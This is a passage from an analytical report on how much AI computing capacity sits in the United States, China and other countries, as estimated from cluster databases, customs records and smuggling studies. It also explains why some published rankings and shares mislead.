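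The ranking can change within days. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, which covered 96 sites, listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and ranked the DayOne campus in Johor, Malaysia, fifth in the world by power. The next version raised its figure for Colossus 2 by 300 megawatts, and the Johor campus fell out of the top five.

A country's share of the capacity in this database would be a poor estimate of its share of world capacity. Suppose 80% of the database's capacity were in the United States. Because the database covers 46% of world capacity, the US would have at least 37% of the world total. The 54% that the database misses could be anywhere, so the US share could be as high as 91%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the missing sites, and there are good reasons to think they differ from the listed ones.

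Epoch AI mostly looks for the sites with the most computing power, which are also the ones journalists and companies talk about. It acknowledges that data centers under 100 megawatts are easier to miss and could add up to a lot of capacity. With few exceptions, it includes only sites that started operating in 2024 or later, which leaves out older data centers that owners may have refitted with accelerators.

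American sites are also easier to document. Many US local governments put permits online, while publication rules vary widely in other countries. Substations are easy to recognize in the United States because they are usually in the open, but in China they are often inside buildings. Epoch AI partly compensates by accepting smaller sites abroad than in the United States. That makes the list more balanced geographically, but a site's country then affects whether it is included.

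Some large American sites are hard to analyze too. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a model based on satellite images that could have provided a comparison, but it sells the model to companies rather than publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

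### Counting sites and counting capacity

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, examines which countries have any accelerators for rent, rather than where the largest clusters are. It covers nine leading cloud providers, which have about 70% of the global market. The study counts cloud regions, which are groups of large data centers that a provider connects and offers to customers as one location. It found 225 regions, of which 132 had accelerators, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports. The regions with accelerators were in 33 countries. In 24 of these countries, the accelerators were suitable for training AI models, and in the other nine they were more suitable for running finished ones.

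The survey helps identify which governments could apply operator rules to a major public cloud at home. Most countries host no accelerators in these clouds, so a rule on renting them out would cover little there. But the survey counts each region once, whether it has a few hundred accelerators or a hundred thousand. It also leaves out clusters that companies build for their own use and those of smaller cloud companies, such as Aolani's hall in Malaysia.

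Counts of sites generally make capacity look more evenly spread than it is, because the largest sites are so much bigger than the rest. For example, TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* counts 230 Chinese clusters and 187 American ones in the old GPU Clusters database, including planned clusters. But in the same database, the operating American systems had about five times as much 16-bit computing power as the Chinese ones.

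The pattern is similar for data centers of all kinds. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, puts the US share at roughly 45% of the world's data center facilities, 60% of their capacity and 75% of their computing power. The first two figures include ordinary data centers with no accelerators. The third matches the share Pilz and colleagues calculated for March 2025.

### An old share quoted as new

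The MUFG analysts wrote in early 2026 that the United States "currently controls about 75%" of the world's frontier AI computing power and that China has 15%. They cited Epoch AI and labeled the figures as estimates for 2025–26, but Epoch AI had dated its shares to May 2025, and the underlying data collection had ended that March.

The operating American, Chinese and European Union systems in the dataset had about 1 million H100e in total, or about 2.5% of world capacity at the end of September 2026. At the growth rates described earlier, even a perfect count from early 2025 would have missed most of the capacity sold by the end of that year.

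Pilz and colleagues counted clusters by location, not by owner or user, so "controls" is also the wrong word. As a share by location, the American figure may still be close, since Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is 72%. The Chinese figure is probably less accurate now. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world capacity at the end of 2025, so a share of 15% would require a great deal of smuggled or foreign-owned capacity inside China.

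### A ranking made mostly of plans

TRG, a US data center company, used 746 entries from the old database to rank countries by total computing power. It gave the United States 39.7 million H100e, the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million and China 400,000. The US figure alone is about twice the capacity of all the accelerators sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so not all of these can be working chips.

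The ranking's totals for the top four countries come almost entirely from planned clusters. Epoch AI's table marks each cluster as existing or planned, and the planned entries for those countries add up to almost exactly the totals in the ranking.

| Country | Total in TRG's ranking | Planned entries in Epoch AI's table | Planned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million H100e | about 37.7 million H100e | 95% |
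| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million H100e | about 22.8 million H100e | 99% |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million H100e | about 7.2 million H100e | 99% |
| South Korea | 5.1 million H100e | about 5.1 million H100e | nearly 100% |

About half of the American total comes from a single rumored Meta campus. Epoch AI marked it as "Unlikely" and gave 2030 as a rough completion date. It estimated the campus's 20 million H100e from the rumored power supply and the performance chips might have by then.

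Adding up the entries also counts some chips twice, because the database often lists successive phases of one site separately, and a later phase can include the chips of an earlier one. The second phase at Abilene, for example, includes the first phase's 100,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues avoided both problems by removing planned systems and dropping earlier phases once later ones replaced them.

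The problem is also visible in the ranking itself, without Epoch AI's table. TRG Datacenters reports about 188,000 chips and 23.1 million H100e for the United Arab Emirates, which would require each chip to have the computing power of more than 120 H100s. Even Nvidia's B300 matches only about 2.5. Large planned sites often had a power figure but no chip count, so they increased the total computing power without adding any chips.

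The ranking still spread widely. The technology writer John Koetsier covered it for Forbes, as he mentions in *Top 10 AI Nations*. UAE Preferred's *UAE Ranks Second Globally in AI Superpower Rankings* (2025) described the Emirates' total as computing power the country "has". In 2026, the data graphics site Voronoi wrote that the top ten countries "operate" clusters equivalent to 79 million H100s.

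The error distorts China's position most. China had the world's second-largest operating capacity in the same database, but the ranking puts it seventh, behind France and India, because the database contains few announced Chinese plans as large as those elsewhere.

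## What do customs records show?

Customs records include accelerators bound for sites that researchers fail to find and cluster databases therefore miss, because importers must declare the chips at the border whichever building they are going to. The newest estimate of national shares, the AI Chip Imports explorer that Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, relies on such records. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself), and the remaining 18% or so in all other countries combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

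### A rising US share

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer, puts the US share of computing power acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. This figure is less reliable than the 72%, which Epoch AI publishes itself. The article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, and it dates the 75% share from the old cluster database to the end of 2025, although that data collection ended in March. A rising US share is still plausible, since the five US hyperscalers' share of ownership has also grown.

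If both customs figures are right, the US share was lower before 2026. At the growth rate described earlier, the world total rose from about 20 million to 32 million H100e in the first half of 2026, so chips from those six months made up 38% of the June total. If the 72% covers everything through June, the United States had received about 68% of the capacity acquired before 2026 (0.62 × 68% + 0.38 × 78% ≈ 72%). If it keeps receiving 78% of new capacity, its share of the total will reach about 76% by mid-2027.

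US companies owned at least 77% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, while roughly 68–72% was in the United States. They therefore had at least 5% of world capacity, or 1 million H100e, abroad. Both estimates could be a few points off, so the difference between them is uncertain.

何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's accelerators by number but 10% of the computing power. The average accelerator in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average one elsewhere. The article attributes this to export controls and to China's reliance on less powerful models.

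### From customs records to computing power

The method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Packaging turns separate pieces of silicon into a usable accelerator. Epoch AI explains that TSMC's version, CoWoS, attaches several pieces of silicon and stacks of fast memory to a single base. Almost every accelerator for a data center outside Taiwan therefore has to leave the island, whichever company designed it.

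Melito and Juniewicz combine customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. In outline, an estimate of this kind takes four steps:

1. Choose the customs codes under which accelerators travel. Nearly all countries use the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a code have the same meaning everywhere. Code 8542.31 covers processors, heading 8471 covers computers, including servers, and heading 8473 includes computer parts.
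2. Separate AI hardware from the other goods under those codes. Price per unit helps, because an AI server costs far more than a laptop.
3. Divide the value of the AI hardware by the price of the chips to get their number, then convert it to H100e.
4. Add up each country's imports, subtract the chips that leave again, and add those that the country makes and keeps.

Suppose the records show $1 billion of AI servers going to one country, and accelerators account for 70% of the price. If they are B300s at $43,000 each, the shipment contains about 16,300 chips, or 41,000 H100e. If they are H100s at their release price of $34,000, it contains about 20,600 chips, or 20,600 H100e. The same customs value can therefore represent about twice as much computing power depending on the model, so the researchers also need evidence on which models each country buys.

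As with the cluster databases, only errors that differ between countries change the shares. Such errors are most likely for China, which buys different accelerator models. The world total can be compared with the sales estimates by You and colleagues. If the customs total is much lower, that would suggest some accelerators travel under codes the researchers left out.

Customs records don't include chips that never cross a border, so the explorer needs production data for China, where Huawei and others make accelerators for the home market. Chips that stay in Taiwan are also missing from the records. If companies moved much of their packaging to the United States, the method would become less useful for the largest market, because a chip packaged in Arizona could go to Texas without a customs declaration.

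### Codes that cover too much

Customs codes give a very different picture if researchers do not separate accelerators from other goods. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, from the trade data website OEC, ranks countries by their imports of all processors in 2023. Hong Kong came first, ahead of China, Singapore and South Korea, and these four accounted for more than half of world imports. Hong Kong ranks first because of re-exports, goods that arrive and then leave for another country.

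World imports under the processor code fell by 15% in 2023, from $356 billion to $304 billion, while the accelerator capacity sold worldwide grew 4.6-fold. Accelerators were evidently a small part of the category. Even at the H100's release price, all the capacity sold in 2023 would have cost only about $44 billion, and much of it crossed borders inside servers, which are recorded under a different code.

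Trade statistics classify a finished product without listing its components. AEI, a US think tank, gives the example of a car in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025): customs officials record the car but don't count its wheels. Similarly, a server with eight accelerators counts as a computer. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that Taiwan's export statistics put AI servers under the same heading as laptops and tablets. Taiwan's monthly exports of computer parts to Malaysia roughly quadrupled in one year, from $15 million to $60.8 million, but the article could say only that these parts "may include" accelerators.

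Exports under the heading for computers mostly reflect where ordinary machines are made. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* reports that China accounted for 40.5% of exports of data-processing machines in 2024. Its data come from BACI, a widely used trade database that groups Taiwan under "Other Asia" instead of listing it separately. BACI is therefore a poor starting point for tracking accelerators, although researchers can use Taiwan's own statistics instead.

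Broad categories also understate growth. The insurer Allianz Trade found that US purchases of advanced AI-related products had tripled since 2023, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. World sales of accelerator capacity grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. Falling prices explain part of the difference, since a dollar bought about 1.7 times as much computing power after two years. Most of the rest probably comes from the other goods in the category.

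A February note from the Federal Reserve (2026) tracks the world's AI-related imports month by month from January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Imports in those early months were mostly not a result of the AI boom, so growth above that level is a better guide to AI demand than the total. Monthly figures are noisy, however. The series fell by 17% between January and February 2022, perhaps because February is shorter and the Lunar New Year holiday fell at its start.

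The Federal Reserve economists' note is only partly an independent check on where the chips are, because it relies on Epoch AI's cluster data through July 2025 for national computing capacity. The economists treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Their import series can help date the boom, but estimating national shares of computing power from it would require converting the imports to chips and H100e.

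### One shipment, two borders

Many accelerators cross more than one border before anyone installs them. Suppose that 1,000 B300 chips worth $43 million leave Taiwan for Malaysia, where a factory builds them into 125 servers worth $60 million. The factory ships the servers to a data center in Texas, and a company in Singapore pays the bill. The chips have a capacity of 2,500 H100e, all of it in the United States. The table shows the results of counting them in four ways, in H100e.

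| Way of counting | Malaysia | Singapore | United States | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports, by first destination | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
| All imports added together | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Sales, by billing address | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Imports minus re-exports, in chips | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Only the last method gives the right answer, and only if the researchers subtract chips rather than dollars. The factory added other parts and its own labor, so Malaysia imported $43 million but exported $60 million. Its net imports in dollars would be minus $17 million, or about minus 400 chips at the price of a B300.

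If a tenth of the world's accelerators reached the United States through factories in other countries, counting by first destination would understate the US share by ten percentage points. Adding all imports together would overstate the shares of countries that assemble servers and understate those of countries that receive chips directly.

Customs declarations name an importer, who may be neither the final owner nor the user. *Covert Compute* (2026), by C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes Megaspeed International, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg and The New York Times reported that it was the largest importer of such hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Even a perfect record of these imports would show where the hardware went but not who controls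 it.

### Cargo under false names

If the factory in the example secretly sent its servers to Shanghai instead of Texas, it would have a reason to lie on the export declaration. The fourth method would then fail too, because the researchers would find the chips entering Malaysia but not leaving.

A server from Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that makes servers with Nvidia chips, took a route like this. The server contained banned Nvidia chips and was found in Shanghai, but Gigabyte said it had shipped it to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte had traced the server to a Malaysian customer but did not know how it got to China. An estimate based only on Taiwan's exports would still place this server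 in Malaysia.

In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The exporter had declared them as "computer components" and planned to send them elsewhere in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Malaysia later intercepted a $12.2 million shipment described as electric components, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports. Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for shipping AI chips of US origin. The requirement should make lawful re-exports easier to trace, but it also gives smugglers another reason to misdescribe their goods.

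Some smugglers declare the chips. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 400 H100s at the release price. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled to China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of world capacity, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The shipments that C4ADS traced amount to less than a thousandth of that median. Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can uncover more. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found servers that China recorded as imports but Malaysia did not record as exports.

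Smuggling distorts China's estimated share proportionally more than the US share. If smugglers divert chips in a third country, the US share is still correct, but the third country's is too high and China's is too low. If they bought the chips in the United States, the US share is too high, by about three percentage points at the median estimate and eight at the top of the interval. Neither case changes the finding that most of the world's capacity is in the United States, but three points would be nearly a third of China's estimated share.

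### Chips acquired and chips in use

The explorer measures the computing power that countries have acquired since 2022. The start date makes little difference, because buyers acquired so few of today's chips before then. But some of the acquired chips may not be installed yet, and owners may have scrapped or moved others.

Installation delays may have left about 4 million of the 20 million H100e idle at the end of 2025, which could considerably change the US share of running capacity. With 68% of the 20 million, the United States would have had 13.6 million H100e. Its share of running capacity would have been 60% if all the idle chips were there and 85% if they were all elsewhere. The true figure is probably much closer to 68%, since data centers everywhere need time to install new hardware, but import records are not enough to determine it.

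Hong Kong has a particularly large stockpile. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage there, awaiting shipment to mainland China. China's government had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so the stockpile is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, or more than 1% of world capacity. A count of Hong Kong's imports would include these chips even though nobody there is using them.

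Chips can also move after their first installation. If the owner exports them without declaring it, they stay in the original country's total indefinitely. Policymakers in the United States are increasingly interested in location verification, or technical methods of finding out where a chip is. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) discusses these methods with Jacob Feldgoise, one of three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who assessed them as a way to enforce export controls. Location verification would also help with statistics, because researchers could update a chip's location after it had passed through customs.

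## How much capacity does China have?

China had roughly 2 million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025, or about 10% of world capacity. Chinese companies used perhaps another million H100e in other countries. Some of the estimates behind these totals are much less reliable than others, because part of the capacity reached China in breach of US export controls and nobody publishes a count of it.

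Most of the figures in the table come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology. The figure for smuggled chips comes from a newer source, Isabel Juniewicz's *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026), which uses two separate models.

| Part | Capacity, end of 2025 | Range | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million H100e | 0.40–0.57 million | 2% |
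| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million H100e | 0.56–1.1 million | 5% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million H100e | 0.29–1.6 million | 3% |
| Total in China | about 2.0 million H100e | about 1.5–3.0 million | 10% |
| Used by Chinese companies abroad | 1.03 million H100e | 0.6–1.8 million | 5% |

The range for the total in China assumes that the errors in its three parts are independent. The total would be 1.2 million if all three parts were at the low end of their ranges, and 3.3 million if all three were at the high end.

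### Legal imports

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's capacity because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Until October 2022, Chinese buyers could import the same Nvidia A100s as everyone else, and they bought about 198,000. After the United States restricted that chip, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips but about the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100. It sold roughly 120,000 of each before new restrictions in October 2023. The H800s make up a quarter of the computing power China has legally imported.

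Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has only about 15% of an H100's computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1.5 million of them by April 2025. They make up three quarters of the accelerators China has legally imported, but less than half of the computing power. Epoch AI puts their cost at almost $18 billion, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e), more than twice the H100's release price. But H100e understates the H20's usefulness because it doesn't count the chip's fast memory. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for running trained models.

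Legal imports nearly stopped in April 2025, when the US began to require a license for the H20. The US relaxed the requirement in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025, the US also allowed sales of the much stronger H200. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. China's legal imports would more than double if its government let in the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

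### Chinese-made chips

Huawei accounts for about 0.7 million of the 0.9 million H100e that Chinese companies had made. Nine smaller designers made the rest, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with about 70,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's counts for several of these companies date from mid-2025, so their total is probably a little low.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. That is a quarter of Nvidia's expected number, but Huawei's chips are much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. In computing power, Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Taking the high end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises the figure to only 6%.

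Huawei's 2026 output would more than double the computing power of all the Ascend chips it had made before. But it would still be less than 3% of the computing power being added worldwide this year, so domestic production alone cannot keep China's share from falling.

The main limit on China's production is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an accelerator's processor. About a third of Huawei's 2026 accelerators depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, also relied on foreign parts. A teardown found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

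### What satellites show at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment in August 2026. That is about 4% of China's capacity at the end of 2025.

The researchers reconstructed the site's growth from satellite images. Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023, but only two of the zones later got enough cooling for AI. To tell whether a building was running, the researchers checked whether the fans on its cooling towers were turning. Many satellites photograph each color a moment apart, so a turning fan leaves colored traces in the image. They saw these traces on Building 1 in June 2025, and in March 2026 they saw water vapor above some of its towers. Building 4 also had cooling towers by then, but they gave off no visible vapor and a crane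 still stood over the building. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

| Date | Buildings in operation | Power for computing equipment | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 (projected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |

The December projection is based on a local government notice that another building had passed a completion step in September, and it allows three months for installing servers.

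In early November, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI published a higher figure for Colossus 2 later that month, which lowers Horinger's share to between 5% and 6%. Horinger has about 14% as much electrical power for computing equipment as Colossus 2, but its Huawei chips do much less computation per watt. If the same three buildings held the kinds of chips in Colossus 2, they would have about 200,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

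The images do not show which chip model a site uses, but the owner of the Horinger site makes its own accelerators, so Epoch AI can reasonably assume that the chips there are Ascends. At a site whose owner might have bought smuggled Nvidia chips, the same images could mean more than twice as much computing power.

### Two ways to estimate smuggling

Juniewicz uses two models to estimate smuggled capacity. One starts with chips that went missing from legitimate sales outside China, and the other starts with sellers of restricted chips inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

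For the first model, Juniewicz collected a dozen cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been diverted toward China. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power: the indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited the cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Juniewicz therefore discounted each case according to the strength of the evidence, then scaled the total up to allow for undetected smuggling.

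Her central assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected 25% of diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. She bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The model's median is about 530,000 H100e, which implies that the detected cases, after discounts, amount to roughly 130,000. If that were 10% of the total, the total would be 1.3 million, and if it were 80%, the total would be about 160,000. The model's full range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is only slightly wider, so most of the uncertainty comes from a detection rate that nobody can observe.

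The second model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and Juniewicz's range for that year is 38 to 150. Sales per seller are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, they would sell 120,000 in total. She assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. The model's median estimate for both years is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million, after allowing for possibly higher sales while the US blocked the H20.

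Epoch AI combines the two models, giving more weight to the first, and arrives at a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the capacity in China at the median and more than half at the top of the interval.

The low end of the combined estimate may be too high. It is higher than the low end of either model because averaging two uncertain estimates narrows the range. That is justified if the models' errors are independent, but both models use five of the same cases as evidence, and some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may have come from the Supermicro case.

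### Other estimates of smuggling

An earlier study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The table converts the estimates to H100e.

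| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about chip models. CNAS assumed a third of the chips were older A100s. ChinaTalk took the same number of chips and counted each as an H100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

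The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's model of sellers come from CNAS. All three are also sensitive to new cases. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Later evidence could lower or raise Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia said that it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, which would remove well over a third of the computing power in Epoch AI's cases. But Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive allegedly helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China through Chinese companies. That is half of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips for both years. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how many of those chips were also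 among Megaspeed's purchases.

### The gap in the Malaysian trade records

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on detected cases. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, just over a quarter of her median estimate for smuggling.

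She calls the pattern "consistent with" smuggling, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that China records the country where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships them. Chinese statistics therefore show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwanese statistics do. If Malaysia records exports the way Taiwan does, a server made in Malaysia and lawfully sold through a third country would also create a gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures. The $3.8 billion could also be too low a starting point, because it presumably excludes Taiwanese servers that only passed through Malaysia.

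Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers in this trade from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain accelerators. They find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 alone. From their own supply chain data, they conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure is the power of complete servers, it equals about 1.2 million H100e if the chips are all H100s, or about 2 million if they are all Blackwells. Both numbers are well above Epoch AI's median, but they cover most of an additional year. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data rather than publishing it.

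The diverted shipments that C4ADS found in trade data were tiny by comparison. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS also found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. That is far too few chips to affect the total, but the records are direct evidence of purchases and identify buyers inside China, which trade statistics cannot do.

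### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 15%

The shares in circulation differ mainly because they count different things.

| Share | What it measures | Date | Smuggled chips | Use abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Capacity owned by Chinese companies | End of 2025 | Excluded | Rentals excluded |
| About 10% | Capacity that has ended up in China since 2022 | Published October 2026 | Not stated | Excluded |
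| About 15% | Capacity of known clusters in China | March 2025 | Only in known clusters | Excluded |
| About 14% | Capacity available to Chinese companies | About the end of 2025 | Included | Included |

The lowest estimate of China's share, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, has the narrowest scope. It counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Epoch AI infers were sold to companies based in China. Adding chips from the smaller Chinese designers raises the share by about one percentage point, and adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises it by three more. The total is then close to the 10% that Epoch AI derives from customs and production data.

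That match suggests that the customs share includes many smuggled chips, though Epoch AI does not say so in its summary. This would not be surprising, since selling these chips is legal in China and buyers there have less reason to hide them from customs than exporters elsewhere do. The timing also supports this conclusion. If the 10% covers everything through June 2026, it represents about 3.2 million H100e, but legal imports and Chinese production had probably reached only about 2 million. Smuggled chips could account for the other 1.2 million, as could the Hong Kong stockpile if the estimate counts Hong Kong as part of China.

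The cluster database's 15% is the weakest of these measures of current capacity in China, because it is the oldest and the database covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

Chinese figures are lower than the sum of the parts. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data from an industry conference that put the country's AI capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ at the 16-bit precision of these data, so this is about 0.8 million H100e. IDC projected 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year, or about 1 million H100e. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the same date. If that figure is also for 16-bit precision, it equals 1.6 million H100e, which is within the range for the total in China.

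### Chinese companies' use of chips abroad

A count by location assigns the capacity that Chinese companies use abroad to the host countries, but that capacity matters for any rule that depends on who the user is. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100e includes both rented chips and clusters that Chinese companies have built abroad, without separating them. Epoch AI's ownership data cannot separate them either, because they exclude rentals and do not track location, though Epoch AI considers it likely that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China.

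ChinaTalk adds up possible sizes for known projects, including those of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and scales up the total to allow for unknown ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through Oracle. ChinaTalk calls the whole category "the mother of all uncertainties". It asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would give a figure. The US government may not have known either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping which Nvidia chips Chinese companies rented abroad.

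A second ChinaTalk article worked backward from the computing needed to train and run China's models, and it also estimated that about 2.8 million H100e are available to Chinese companies in total. The two authors compared estimates only after finishing, so the agreement makes the total somewhat more credible. It is little evidence for the amount abroad, because an error in that figure could be offset by an error in the estimate of smuggling. ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within a factor of ten.

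ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on distant chips, because of the delay in communicating with them, but this seems wrong. During training, chips exchange data mainly with others in the same cluster, and the developer only has to send data and instructions, then collect the finished model. A reader of the article raised a similar objection and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

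Smuggled chips and chips abroad together make up just over half of the capacity in the first table. Grunewald puts their share at "almost half" as of November 2026. The research firm Rhodium Group reaches a compatible result in *Recursive Self-Denial*, projecting that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access and an end to H200 licenses would double the ratio of US capacity to the capacity available to Chinese firms in 2027, from 6 to 12.

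The capacity that Chinese companies use abroad may already be shrinking. Nanos and colleagues report that data center operators with Chinese tenants have been trying to sell their Nvidia chips since the US remote-access rule of November 2026. Before the rule, Chinese companies may have used a large part of some host countries' capacity. If none of the 1 million H100e in ChinaTalk's figure were in the United States, they would make up more than a quarter of all capacity outside the US and China.

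## How much is in the rest of the world?

Countries other than the United States and China had about 5.8 million H100e in mid-2026. This estimate applies the 18% left over from Epoch AI's customs-based shares to a world total of 32 million H100e, assuming the shares run through June. At the end of 2025, roughly 68% of world capacity was in the US and 10% in China. The remaining 22% was about 4.4 million H100e, less than the roughly 5 million that Google owned.

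The rest of the world's capacity is growing, but its share is shrinking. 何 reports that the US received 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026, which leaves 22% for all other countries, including China. The totals above imply that the rest of the world received about 12% (1.4 million of 12 million H100e). If that continues, it will have about 8 million H100e at the end of December, or 16% of the world total.

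Foreign companies own or use much of this capacity. At the end of 2025, US companies had at least 1 million H100e abroad by the estimates above, and Chinese companies used about 1 million outside China. The two amounts overlap because Chinese companies rent some of these chips from US cloud companies, as ByteDance does from Oracle in Malaysia.

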